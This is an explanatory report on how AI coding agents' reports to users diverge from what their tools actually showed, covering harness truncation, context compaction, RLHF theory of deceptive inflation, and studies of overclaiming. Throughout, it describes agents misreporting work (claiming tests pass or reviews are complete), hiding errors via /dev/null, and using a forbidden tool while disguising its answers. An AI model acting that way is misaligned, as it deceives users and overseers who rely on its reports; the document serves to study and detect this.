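# What AI Agents See and Their Users Do Not: Records and Guarantees about Environment State

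## How environment state reaches the agent and the user

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, together with the software that runs it. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can open files, run commands, query a database or call an outside service, and it chains many such steps to finish a task. Along the way it reads a lot that its user usually never reads, such as error messages, command output and the contents of files. At the end it writes the user a report of what it did and found. The user decides whether to accept the work based largely on that report.

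The user wants to know the environment state, which is the actual condition of the files, programs, accounts and services that the agent reads or changes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of why this is difficult. It noted that people who rated ChatGPT's answers did not see the web pages the model had read before answering. In its worked example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and redirects the error messages to /dev/null, which discards anything sent to it on Unix systems. A user who sees no error cannot tell whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failed installation.

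### The agent loop

The model in an agent only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that passes messages between it and the tools, carries out the tool calls and usually writes the log. Anthropic describes Claude Code, its coding agent, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in the shell". The harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. A single turn can include hundreds of calls. The accumulated text is the model's context, and it is the model's only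 source of information about the current state of the environment.

The loop stops when the model returns a message with no tool call, and that message is the report. Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for", but nothing in the loop Bolin describes checks such a statement against the disk. Because the stopping rule depends only on whether the message contains a tool call, a run can end normally with the work half done.

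The harness also keeps a log while the loop runs. Claude Code, for example, writes each message, tool use and result to a plaintext file on the local machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. An interface, such as a terminal, desktop app or chat channel, shows the user part of this. The harness therefore both runs the tools and records what happened. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who examines the run afterwards has only the harness's record of what happened.

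### Three failed tests on their way to the screen

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a payments service and get its 40 tests passing. The agent edits the code and runs the tests with pytest, a common Python test runner. The result is 37 passes and 3 failures. Pytest prints a closing line with these totals and returns an exit status, a number that is zero for success and nonzero for failure.

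The exit status can be lost at the first step, in the shell that runs the command. Agents often shorten output by piping it through head or tail, which keep only the first or last lines. The exit status of a pipeline is the exit status of its last command, according to *Pipelines*, a page of GNU's Bash manual. Tail succeeds at printing lines, so the shell returns zero even if pytest failed. Tail still keeps the test totals, because pytest prints them last, but head can cut them off.

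*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) found this in coding agents whose instruction files contained out-of-date test commands. Pytest found no tests and exited with an error, the pipe turned the error into a success, and in 19 of 40 such runs by Anthropic's Sonnet model the first check of the fix ran no tests. The Haiku model sent the error text to /dev/null in 16 of its 38 runs. The same thing happens in Lang and colleagues' example, although programmers also discard error text innocently, to cut noise. The stale commands did not change whether the agents fixed the bug, so a reader of the finished code could not have told that the check ran no tests. The shell option pipefail preserves the failing status, but it cannot recover error text that the agent has discarded.

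The harness then shortens long output before it enters the model's context. Anthropic's *Tools reference* gives the limits for Claude Code. The harness includes a failed command's output in full up to roughly 10,000 characters. If the output is longer, the model gets an excerpt of about that length, taken from the start and end, with no path to a fuller copy. If the payments tests print 25,000 characters of error traces, the totals should still appear at the end of the excerpt, but the trace that explains one of the three failures may not. For a successful command, the limit is roughly 30,000 characters, and beyond that the model gets a saved file with a short preview from the start.

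These rules make the lost exit status a bigger problem. If the agent pipes the tests through tee, a program that copies output to a file, the shell returns tee's exit status of zero, and the harness treats the run as a success even if tests failed. If the output is very long, the model gets a preview of the beginning, but pytest prints its totals at the end. The model can find them by opening the saved file, but it may not open it. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* for Codex also includes a cap on the tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) stored per tool output, with 12,000 as the sample value.

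Even when the totals reach the context, they may not stay there, because a model can take in only so much text at once. When the context grows too long, the harness compacts it, usually by replacing the older history with a summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes almost the same case, in which an agent patches a bug, runs pytest and hits the context limit just as the failures come back. If compaction keeps the decision to patch but discards the failure details, the agent may never fix the bug.

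Summaries can also add unsupported information. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 667 summaries written by the compaction step of OpenClaw, an agent system. Nearly all the entries that recorded exact identifiers had a source in the tool outputs or the previous summary, but 67.7% of the entries under open to-dos had no source in either. The true share is probably lower, because the automated judge that sorted the entries is biased towards labelling them unsupported. Min and Chen also traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the action carried out a specific summary entry, and only 4 of those 29 entries had support in the tool outputs. After compaction, the agent cannot distinguish the summariser's guesses from what a tool returned.

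In the payments case, compaction could turn "3 failed, cause unknown" into "remaining: fix rounding in refunds", a diagnosis that appears in no tool output. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) likewise concludes that compaction can omit facts and also change the status of the information it keeps. Some harnesses warn the model about this. According to *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), Claude Code tells the model after compaction that the summary may be out of date and where to read the full transcript.

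The model then reports to the user. With the test totals in its context, it may write that 37 of 40 tests pass and three still fail. It may also falsely write that the service is repaired and the tests pass, or write something true but unhelpful, such as "fixed the main payment flow and ran the tests". Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a similar session in which three tests fail, the agent edits the code, the tests pass on a second run and the model closes with "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." If the model had written the same sentence after a failed second run, the user could not have told the difference from the sentence alone. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the 435 reports they sampled.

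The record may well contain the totals when the report does not, but it contains only what the harness logged. If the harness logs the shortened output, the full output is missing from the record too. Dai and colleagues found that one widely used harness omitted some of the model's replies entirely.

The last step is what the screen shows the user. In the simulated session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the model receives 1,200 tokens of test output, while the user sees a line saying that the tests are running and the number that passed. A similar display would show the payments developer that 37 tests passed, but the developer would have to remember that there are 40 to know that three did not. An operator who builds a product on the same software can choose to show only the final message.

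### Three different gaps

The developer who reads "payments service repaired, tests passing" may be reading a false sentence for quite different reasons.

A disclosure gap occurs when the agent sees something that the user does not. For example, the line "3 failed, 37 passed" was in the model's context but appeared neither in the report nor on the screen. Anyone can detect the gap by comparing the report with a complete record.

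In an observation gap, the agent's own view of the environment was wrong. The pipe hid the exit status, `head` cut off the totals, and the model reported success, which was consistent with the output it had received. Comparing the report with the record doesn't reveal the error, because the record contains the same truncated output. Someone has to rerun the tests or inspect the service directly to find it.

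In an access gap, the record contains the fact, but the user cannot obtain or read the record. The log may sit on a server where the developer has no account, or somebody may have deleted it under a retention rule. It may also be on the developer's own disk, as thousands of lines of machine-readable text that nobody has time to read. A right to the log and a decent viewer would close this gap, but they would not help the developer whose agent never received the totals.

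### Users, operators, providers and tool owners

Which gaps each party can close depends on what that party holds. The user is the person the agent works for, and the operator is the organisation that runs the agent and often holds its logs. The model provider runs the model and answers the harness's requests. The tool owner controls a service that the agent calls. In the payments case, the tool owner might be a card processor whose test system the code contacts.

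| Party | Normally sees | Normally does not see |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request, the report, the finished code and whatever the interface displays | Most tool output |
| Operator | The record, if the harness saves one and the operator keeps it | Events that the harness did not log |
| Model provider | Each prompt the harness sends, with tool outputs as the harness shortened them | The environment itself, and any text cut before sending |
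| Tool owner | The requests that reached its service and the answers it returned | The user's task, the rest of the run and the report |

One party can hold several of these roles. A developer who runs a coding agent on a personal laptop is both user and operator, and the record is a file in the home folder. The same developer may see only a chat window when working through an employer's platform.

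Bolin explains that Codex resends the conversation history with every request, so the provider receives nearly everything the model reads. OpenAI chose this design partly to support customers who opt for zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep their data. A provider may therefore receive almost the whole run but be unable to produce any of it later. If a provider does store the calls, its copy is a record the harness did not write. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues found that the provider's copy matched, byte for byte, a log they had kept outside the harness.

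Tool owners see much less of the environment, but they see it directly. For example, a harness has the refund request it sent and the response it received, while the card processor can see whether the refund went through.

### Long, unattended and delegated work

A developer who watches a five-minute session can notice a failed test, but Yang and colleagues observe that developers rarely follow each action, and that many hand off a task and come back to a report, which then becomes the main account of what changed. Agents that resume the work in a fresh context also depend on such reports. If the payments report wrongly lists all 40 tests as passing, the next agent may believe it and look for the fault elsewhere.

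Longer runs make this worse because they are compacted repeatedly. Each new summary relies on the previous one for older events, so an error can remain after the output that would have exposed it is gone. Min and Chen also found that compaction kept producing new unsupported entries. Summaries averaged about four unsupported decisions and to-dos, whether they came first in a run or later.

An agent may write its report before a background command finishes. In Claude Code, a command has a time limit of two minutes by default, which the model can raise to as much as ten. If an ordinary test command is still running at the limit, the harness generally moves it to the background and the agent continues working. The harness sends the model an explicit message that the command did not complete. But if the payments tests take three minutes and the model writes its report after two and a half, there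 are no totals yet to report.

The main agent can hand part of a task to a subagent, which is a separate session with its own context. The main agent receives only the subagent's final text, not the tool outputs behind it. In Anthropic's simulated session, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns 420. Claude Code runs subagents in the background by default. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex enables its multi-agent tools by default and allows up to six agent threads at once.

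Suppose the payments agent hands the testing to a subagent, which sees the 3 failures but returns "refund logic fixed and tested". The subagent's omission is a disclosure gap, and it creates an observation gap for the main agent. The main agent can then repeat the claim to the developer without contradicting anything in its own context, because the totals are in the subagent's tool output, which neither the main agent nor the developer has read.

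## Why training on partial observations can reward hidden failures

An agent that reports "fixed and tested" when three tests are failing may have made an innocent mistake, or it may have learned to write that way in training. Developers train agents partly on ratings from people or programs that, like users, often have access to only part of a run. If a run with a hidden failure is rated above a run with a visible one, training makes hidden failures more common, even though nobody asked for them. Lang and colleagues worked out when this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method in which people compare pairs of outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

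### From the true return to G_obs

In the model, a state is a full description of the environment at one moment, such as which packages are on a machine and whether an installation failed. The agent sees the state and picks an action, which leads to the next state, sometimes partly by chance. Each state has a reward, a number that measures how good the state really is for the person. A whole run is a sequence of states s, and its true return G(s) is the sum of their rewards.

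In ordinary RLHF, an evaluator compares two runs and picks the one they think is better. The evaluator is usually assumed to be Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they make mistakes, but less often when the runs differ more in return. They prefer run s to run s′ with probability σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where G is a run's return, σ is the S-shaped logistic function and β sets how reliable the evaluator is. With enough comparisons, the difference in return between any two runs can be calculated from these probabilities. This determines G up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best. An evaluator who sees everything can therefore teach the right goal despite making mistakes.

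Lang and colleagues then restrict the evaluator's view. The evaluator now sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and several different runs can produce the same log. The evaluator holds a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which gives a probability to each run that might lie behind the log, and values the log at the average return under that belief. The training system still treats the choices as if the evaluator had seen the runs themselves. It therefore learns a different return:

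G_obs(s) = the sum, over all runs s′, of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

G_obs is the return as it looks to the evaluator. Two runs with the same log have the same G_obs, even if different things happened in them. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Training pushes towards the policy with the highest J_obs, the average G_obs, but the person would want the policy with the highest J, the average G.

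### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator overestimates a run when G_obs is higher than G and underestimates it when G_obs is lower. For any policy, J_obs equals J plus the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error across all its runs.

A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to some reference policy, if its average overestimation error is higher and it also looks better to the evaluator. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower but it actually performs worse. Neither definition depends on what the agent intends. An overjustifying agent gives up real value to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

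Their main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It compares a policy that is optimal for G_obs but not for G with one that is optimal for G but not for G_obs. The first, which training selects, must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It looks better than the truly optimal policy but is worse, so G_obs minus G must be larger for it. By the sum above, either its overestimation error is higher, which is deceptive inflation because it also looks better, or its underestimation error is lower, which is overjustification because it is also worse. The theorem does not establish how large the loss is, or whether a real training run would reach the optimum.

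### Installing software

In the graphics-driver example, the agent first installs the drivers, worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. A successful CUDA installation is worth 10 and a visible failure is worth −5. A hidden failure is worth −5 − r, where r is how much the person minds not being told. Redirecting errors to /dev/null doesn't hide the success message, so a successful installation appears in the log with or without the redirect. The evaluator has to guess how the run went only when the log does not mention CUDA.

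Suppose the evaluator assigns some probability to a hidden failure and otherwise assumes that the agent stopped after installing the drivers. If the chance that CUDA installs successfully is above one in three, the best policy is to try installing it and leave any errors visible. But training favors hiding errors whenever the evaluator's probability of a hidden failure is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, so an evaluator who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure still rewards the agent for concealing it. The remaining 20% chance that the agent stopped after the drivers is enough to make the evaluator rate a silent log slightly higher than a visible error.

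Making the evaluator more suspicious does not always help. If CUDA has less than a one-in-three chance of installing, the agent should stop after the drivers. Plain RLHF never selects that policy if installation is possible at all, because stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while trying and hiding errors produces it only after a failure and otherwise shows a success. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, r = 1, and the evaluator is 90% sure that an ambiguous log hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the evaluator values it at −4.4. Trying with errors visible is worth −2.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly, so training selects it even though stopping is better. This is called overjustification: the agent tries something that will probably fail in order to show that it is hiding nothing.

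Lang and colleagues' other example is an agent installing NumPy, a Python library. By default, the installer prints only errors, so no output can mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent skipped it. If the evaluator is too trusting, the agent learns to skip the installation, and if the evaluator is too distrustful, the agent learns to produce a verbose log that the evaluator would rather not have.

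Lang and colleagues also ran experiments on these examples. They generated choices from a simulated evaluator, fitted a reward to those choices and computed the policy that maximised it. In the CUDA example, the policy switched between hiding and showing errors exactly where the theory predicted, and in the NumPy example, all but four of the tested settings matched the theory. The experiments confirm the algebra, but they involved no human raters or language model, so they provide little evidence of how often deployed systems behave this way.

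### A threshold for hiding a failure

Suppose the payments agent runs a database update, and the command prints nothing when it succeeds. In this simplified example with invented numbers, success is worth 5 to the developer and failure −5. A hidden failure is worth −6, because someone may build on the broken database before noticing.

An evaluator who sees a silent log and assigns probability p to success rates it 5p − 6(1 − p), or 11p − 6. A visible failure gets −5, so a hidden failure gets the higher rating once p exceeds 1/11. Showing the failure honestly gets the higher rating only if the evaluator is more than about 91% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

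This can happen even when the evaluator allows for hidden failures. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time, so the evaluator sets p at 0.8 and rates every silent log at 2.8. One agent hides all its failures, so it always gets 2.8, which is also its true average value (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 6). The other agent shows its failures and has a true average of 3, but it gets 2.8 for its silent successes and −5 for its failures, an average rating of only 1.24. The evaluator is right on average about the agent that hides failures, but still rates it far above the better agent.

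The error would disappear if the evaluator knew which agent produced each log, because silence from the honest agent always means success. Lang and colleagues show more generally that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly. They call this case unrealistic, and it is especially unrealistic in training because the policy keeps changing.

The threshold rises if the evaluator opens some of the logs. Suppose the evaluator opens a fraction q of the silent logs, finds any hidden failure in them and rates it at its true value of −6. A hidden failure then earns an average of 11p(1 − q) − 6, which is more than a visible one earns only if p exceeds 1/(11(1 − q)).

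| Share of silent logs opened | Trust p above which hiding a failure pays |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Half | 18% |
| Nine in ten | 91% |
| More than ten in eleven | Hiding never pays |

A heavier penalty for a discovered cover-up would have the same effect with fewer checks.

These figures hold only if the log contains the failure. If the agent sent the error text to /dev/null, the log won't include it. The log may still include the command with the redirect, so an evaluator who reads commands as well as outputs would know that something could be missing.

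### Modelling what the evaluator can see

Part of the problem is that the training system wrongly assumes the evaluator saw everything. If the developer knew the evaluator's beliefs, the system could look for a return function that explains the evaluator's choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings of their two examples. Plain RLHF failed to find the best policy in any of them, while the corrected version found it in three, one of which they attributed to luck.

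The correction cannot always work, because different return functions can lead the evaluator to make exactly the same choices. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity, which is the set of return functions that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation. Adding any of them to the true return does not change the evaluator's choices, so collecting more comparisons does not help.

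The CUDA example has this ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices determine only an average of the two rewards. The learner could give a very high reward to success with errors suppressed and a correspondingly low one to success with errors visible, and still predict every choice correctly. An agent trained on that reward would hide errors even though the developer had modelled the evaluator's view perfectly. There is no ambiguity in the NumPy example, so the choices determine the return. Lang and colleagues also construct a case where some of the compatible return functions lead to worse behaviour than plain RLHF.

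Where there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return. This guarantee does not cover larger errors. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) explains that a developer who assumes the evaluator's beliefs match reality, as classical RLHF does, loses the guarantee and again learns G_obs.

For agents, changing what the evaluator sees looks more promising than modelling what the evaluator believes. A log of each command and its output would remove the ambiguity in the CUDA example, because it would show whether errors were suppressed during installation. Lang and colleagues mention a cheaper compromise of mixing a few ratings based on full observation with many based on partial observation.

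### Would a well-intentioned assistant hide anything?

In these examples the agent learns the wrong goal. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an assistant with the right goal would ever withhold information. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. In the partially observable version, each may see only part of the world. The assistant interferes with observations if it takes an action that leaves the person less informed than another available action would, when both have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward.

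Sometimes a well-intentioned assistant reveals its failures without any added incentive. In one example, it installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person can run an experiment that gains 1 if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the person doesn't run the experiment, because it would lose 0.5 on average. With a log, the person runs it only when CUDA works, so the average gain is 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with observations to reach the best outcome.

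One reason an assistant might interfere with what a person sees is that it knows something the person does not. Suppose the person is choosing from a list of ten CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the other software. If it cannot tell the person, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. It would not need to do this if it could send the person any message it wanted. However, Emmons and colleagues caution that real messages take time to read and that people can misunderstand them.

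The assistant may also alter what the person sees to learn their preferences. Suppose it needs to know whether the person prefers machines with graphics processors or ordinary processors, but only ordinary ones are available. It could make one of them look like a graphics machine and watch which the person picks. This incentive disappears if the person can tell the assistant their preference.

Human error gives the assistant a reason to interfere even when neither side has private information. In the paper's example, one of two command options is better, by either 1 or 7 points. A person can learn which option is better and by how much from the full manual, but only which is better from a short summary. A Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes when the difference is small. After reading the summary, this person always expects a difference of 4. With β = 1, they gain about 3.93 on average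 with the summary and about 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant does slightly better by showing the summary.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products, with an assistant that could hide information about some of them from the person. When the assistant had no private information, hiding anything lowered the payoff. As the assistant gained private information, or the person chose more randomly, hiding more became worthwhile.

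In one sense, the shortened list of CUDA versions hides nothing, because a person who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, which accounts for what the person can infer from knowing the assistant's policy. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, in which the assistant does not interfere in this sense. The result does not guarantee that people would follow their policy in that pair. In the example with the two machines, the person would have to signal a preference for graphics machines through an otherwise meaningless choice between two ordinary ones.

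An omission from a report therefore does not by itself show that training has gone wrong, since a good assistant would also leave things out. But a coding agent can write to its user, so it has little reason to hide one fact to convey another. It can say which versions are incompatible and leave the full list where the user can find it.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Lang and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality an optimistic assumption and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. Their assumption about beliefs is harder to defend, because no evaluator has a probability for every possible sequence of a computer's states. People have expectations about a few features that matter to them, such as whether the tests passed, and these expectations vary from person to person. This weakens the proposed correction more than it weakens the warning, because a hidden failure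 can look better than a visible one under many different beliefs.

The model also assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the environment, and not directly on the agent's actions. This is often false for current agents, because the main thing the evaluator reads may be the agent's own report. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are growing, but they leave such cases out of their analysis. Hiding a failure is probably easier than the model suggests, because an agent that writes its own report can do it with a false sentence, without the kind of technical trick needed in the CUDA example. However, a false statement at least gives a reader a specific claim to check against the record.

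Even an evaluator who sees everything can reward the wrong behaviour, because people mispredict consequences that only appear later. *RLHS* (2025) treats this problem as separate from partial observability. A developer could read every line of the payments agent's log and still approve a repair that fails at the end of the month.

### Evidence from trained language models

Lang and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) as empirical support. In a 2026 post, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll ask whether the evidence in that paper is valid, so relying on the paper alone would be unwise.

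*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributes false claims its production model o3 made about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The paper also suggests that graders may rate a report that admits partial coverage below one that claims to be complete, but it does not test this.

The controlled experiments use much smaller models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, applied Lang and colleagues' framework to language agents. In one task, the agents answered questions by searching, but they also had a forbidden tool that gave them the correct answers. They almost never used it before training on task success, and used it nearly every time afterwards. This fits the prediction that training favours gains the evaluator cannot see.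 The evidence that training makes agents' reports misleading is weaker, because the agents presented the forbidden answers as ordinary search results in only a minority of cases. Results were mixed in a role-playing task where agents could confess or conceal a mistake. Li and colleagues write that training drove deception to nearly 100% on all tasks, but in their figures, the largest model's deception fell by more than half on the role-playing task.

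In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a threshold much like the one in the database example. In their code task, a model judges whether a program is correct. If it answers that the program has a bug, it must supply an input that exposes the bug, and it gets a reward only if a checker finds that the input works. If it answers that the program is correct, it gets a fixed reward without any check, so it can always earn that reward by bluffing when the program has a bug. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that the model would stay honest if its success rate at exposing bugs, times the reward for exposing one, exceeded the reward for bluffing.

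They tested this in seven conditions, which also included logic problems and school mathematics. No run above the threshold collapsed, which they defined as giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. Runs well below it did collapse. Some runs just below it recovered because the checker rewarded only valid answers. The models got better at producing those answers, and honesty began to earn more reward than bluffing before bluffing had taken over. A control gave rewards for honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start, and all nine control runs below the threshold collapsed.

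On one version of the logic task, the collapsed models could still distinguish true from false cases internally. Increasing the reward for honesty helped only up to a point. When the expected reward for exposing a bug was three times the reward for the bluff, both code models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy.

These experiments involve rewards that favour one kind of answer over another. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied a reward that ignored disclosure. They took a small model that already admitted many of its failures and trained it on arithmetic puzzles in twenty separate runs, using the same procedure each time. A program checked only whether the solution was correct. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average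 was 63%, compared with 68% before training, and half the runs ended above the starting point. Training on outcomes therefore does not inevitably produce hidden failures. When the reward does not depend on disclosure, small accidents of training can determine how often the model admits failure. In one test, changing only how the computer grouped its floating-point calculations moved the rate from 19% to 85%.

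Training still put some pressure on the model not to admit failure. A failed attempt gets a low reward, so training makes everything in it less likely, including the sentence that admits the failure. In three pairs of runs, shielding that sentence from this effect raised the admission rate by 19 percentage points on average, but larger follow-ups did not show that it made runs more consistent. Penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts roughly halved the spread between runs, but the model solved fewer puzzles.

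A developer can also reward admissions directly. In Feng and colleagues' code experiments, this restored admissions only if the model still sometimes made them, because training cannot reinforce an action that never occurs. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a related problem in simple text-based games with a visible reward and a hidden safety goal. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters settled on strategies that earned the visible reward before trying the safe strategy, and further training did not correct them. Whether the same happens to agents that use tools remains to be tested.

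## How often agents' reports depart from what they saw

The training experiments mostly used small models and simple tasks. Studies of full-size agents measure misreporting more directly, by comparing agents' reports with their tool outputs.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' reports with logs in 5,115 coding sessions and found that the reports referred to about one action in eleven. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Brevity alone is not a problem, because a developer has no use for a list of 59 actions. But a report misleads when it omits or misstates something that would change what the user does next, such as three failing tests.

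### Reviews that skipped files

In OverclaimBench, the test suite behind *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, an agent must review a set of files and report how it scoped the review. The five scenarios are a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release, a security audit, a review of infrastructure settings, a check of mathematical proofs and a planning brief based on a software team's backlog. An agent could read everything, because the tools work, no files are missing and each set of files fits in the context of every model tested. Eight commercial models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ran in Claude Code.

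The researchers counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file reached the context of the agent or one of its subagents. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged each report against the list of untouched files. It classified 19.6% of the reports from incomplete runs as admitting the gap, 27.5% as not mentioning it and 52.8% as falsely claiming a complete review. The researchers call the last two groups misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, or about 55% of all runs.

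The commercial models misled in different ways:

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
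| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 4% | 40% | 56% |

Gemini has fewer runs because it refused the three code reviews. Grok made the fewest false claims, but mostly because it said nothing about the files it had skipped. Opus 5 always addressed the question, but gave a false answer more often than a true one. Grok would therefore rank first if only false statements were counted, and Opus 5 would rank first on disclosure. The open-weight models misled in 65% to 85% of their incomplete runs, which is within the same range as the others. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were not reliably more honest about incomplete reviews.

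Each scenario also contained between one and four planted defects. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of them, agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%, and agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%. The false claim therefore did not cause the extra misses. Detection depended on whether the agent had read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the evidence and 1.8% when they had not. When an agent admits a gap, the payments developer knows that someone still needs to look, even though the agent missed the defect.

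Touching every file also doesn't guarantee that an agent has read most of the content. In 17.8% of the runs in which the agent touched every file, it read less than half of the lines.

Another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models tested whether agents could solve the problem by splitting the reading among subagents. Agents had to delegate in half the runs and were forbidden to in the rest. Delegation increased the share of runs that touched every file, though not clearly for GPT-5.6-terra. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the Claude models misled more often with subagents than without, and the GPT models misled almost every time in both conditions. Explicit false claims were less common overall with delegation, but agents still made them in 50.3% of the incomplete delegated reviews.

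Some of these claims may be honest mistakes. The researchers counted files using tool outputs from both the main agent and its subagents, but the main agent may only have repeated what a subagent told it. According to the same paper, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

The rates apply to demanding reviews rather than everyday requests. The researchers used large file sets and spread the evidence for each defect across several files, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between providers.

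### Reports from real coding sessions

Developers' complaints are one source of evidence about ordinary work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes it found, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by saying that a deployment had succeeded when it had not. This figure is a share of objections, not of sessions, and it excludes every false report that the developer believed or corrected without comment.

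Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of objections about misreporting rose, while objections of all kinds became less frequent per user message. This is weak evidence that agents are becoming less honest. The rise is not statistically significant within either editor or terminal sessions. Misreporting makes up a larger share of objections in terminal sessions (26.66%) than in editor sessions (20.36%), so the growing use of terminal agents may explain part of the trend.

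Yang and colleagues sampled reports instead of relying on complaints, and checked them against the earlier conversation and tool outputs. They labelled a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. The absence of a test was not enough by itself to make a claim unfaithful. Of the 162 reports with at least one unfaithful claim, 62 contained one, 43 two and 57 three or more. One researcher annotated the reports and another verified the labels. The total may be an undercount, because some claims remained unresolved and others may have been left off the list of claims to check.

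To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Overstated success accounted for 69.3% of them. In one case the agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed.

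Misreported observations made up 13.3%. One agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported that there were now 14. Another filtered a code checker's output down to a line with the number of files checked (236), then reported "All clean". That line can also appear when the checker finds problems.

In 8.3% of the claims, the agent applied real evidence to the wrong thing. One agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of an older version. The last category, faulty technical explanations, made up 12.4% of claims and included guesses about the cause of a bug that were presented as fact. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because a claim can belong to more than one category. The figures cover only errors that users noticed and agents conceded, so subtler errors may follow a different pattern.

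Resolving a challenged claim took a median of three further user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. The recorded time includes waiting for tools and doesn't measure the developer's labour. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages during these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. Some of this dissatisfaction was probably with software that still did not work, rather than with the agent's report.

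Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found that 63 had no supporting action in the log. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the text of the test files. In another, the agent reported creating a pull request when it had only inspected existing checks. The sample came from claims that simple matching could not settle, so 63 in 99 is not an estimate of how often agents' claims in general are unsupported.

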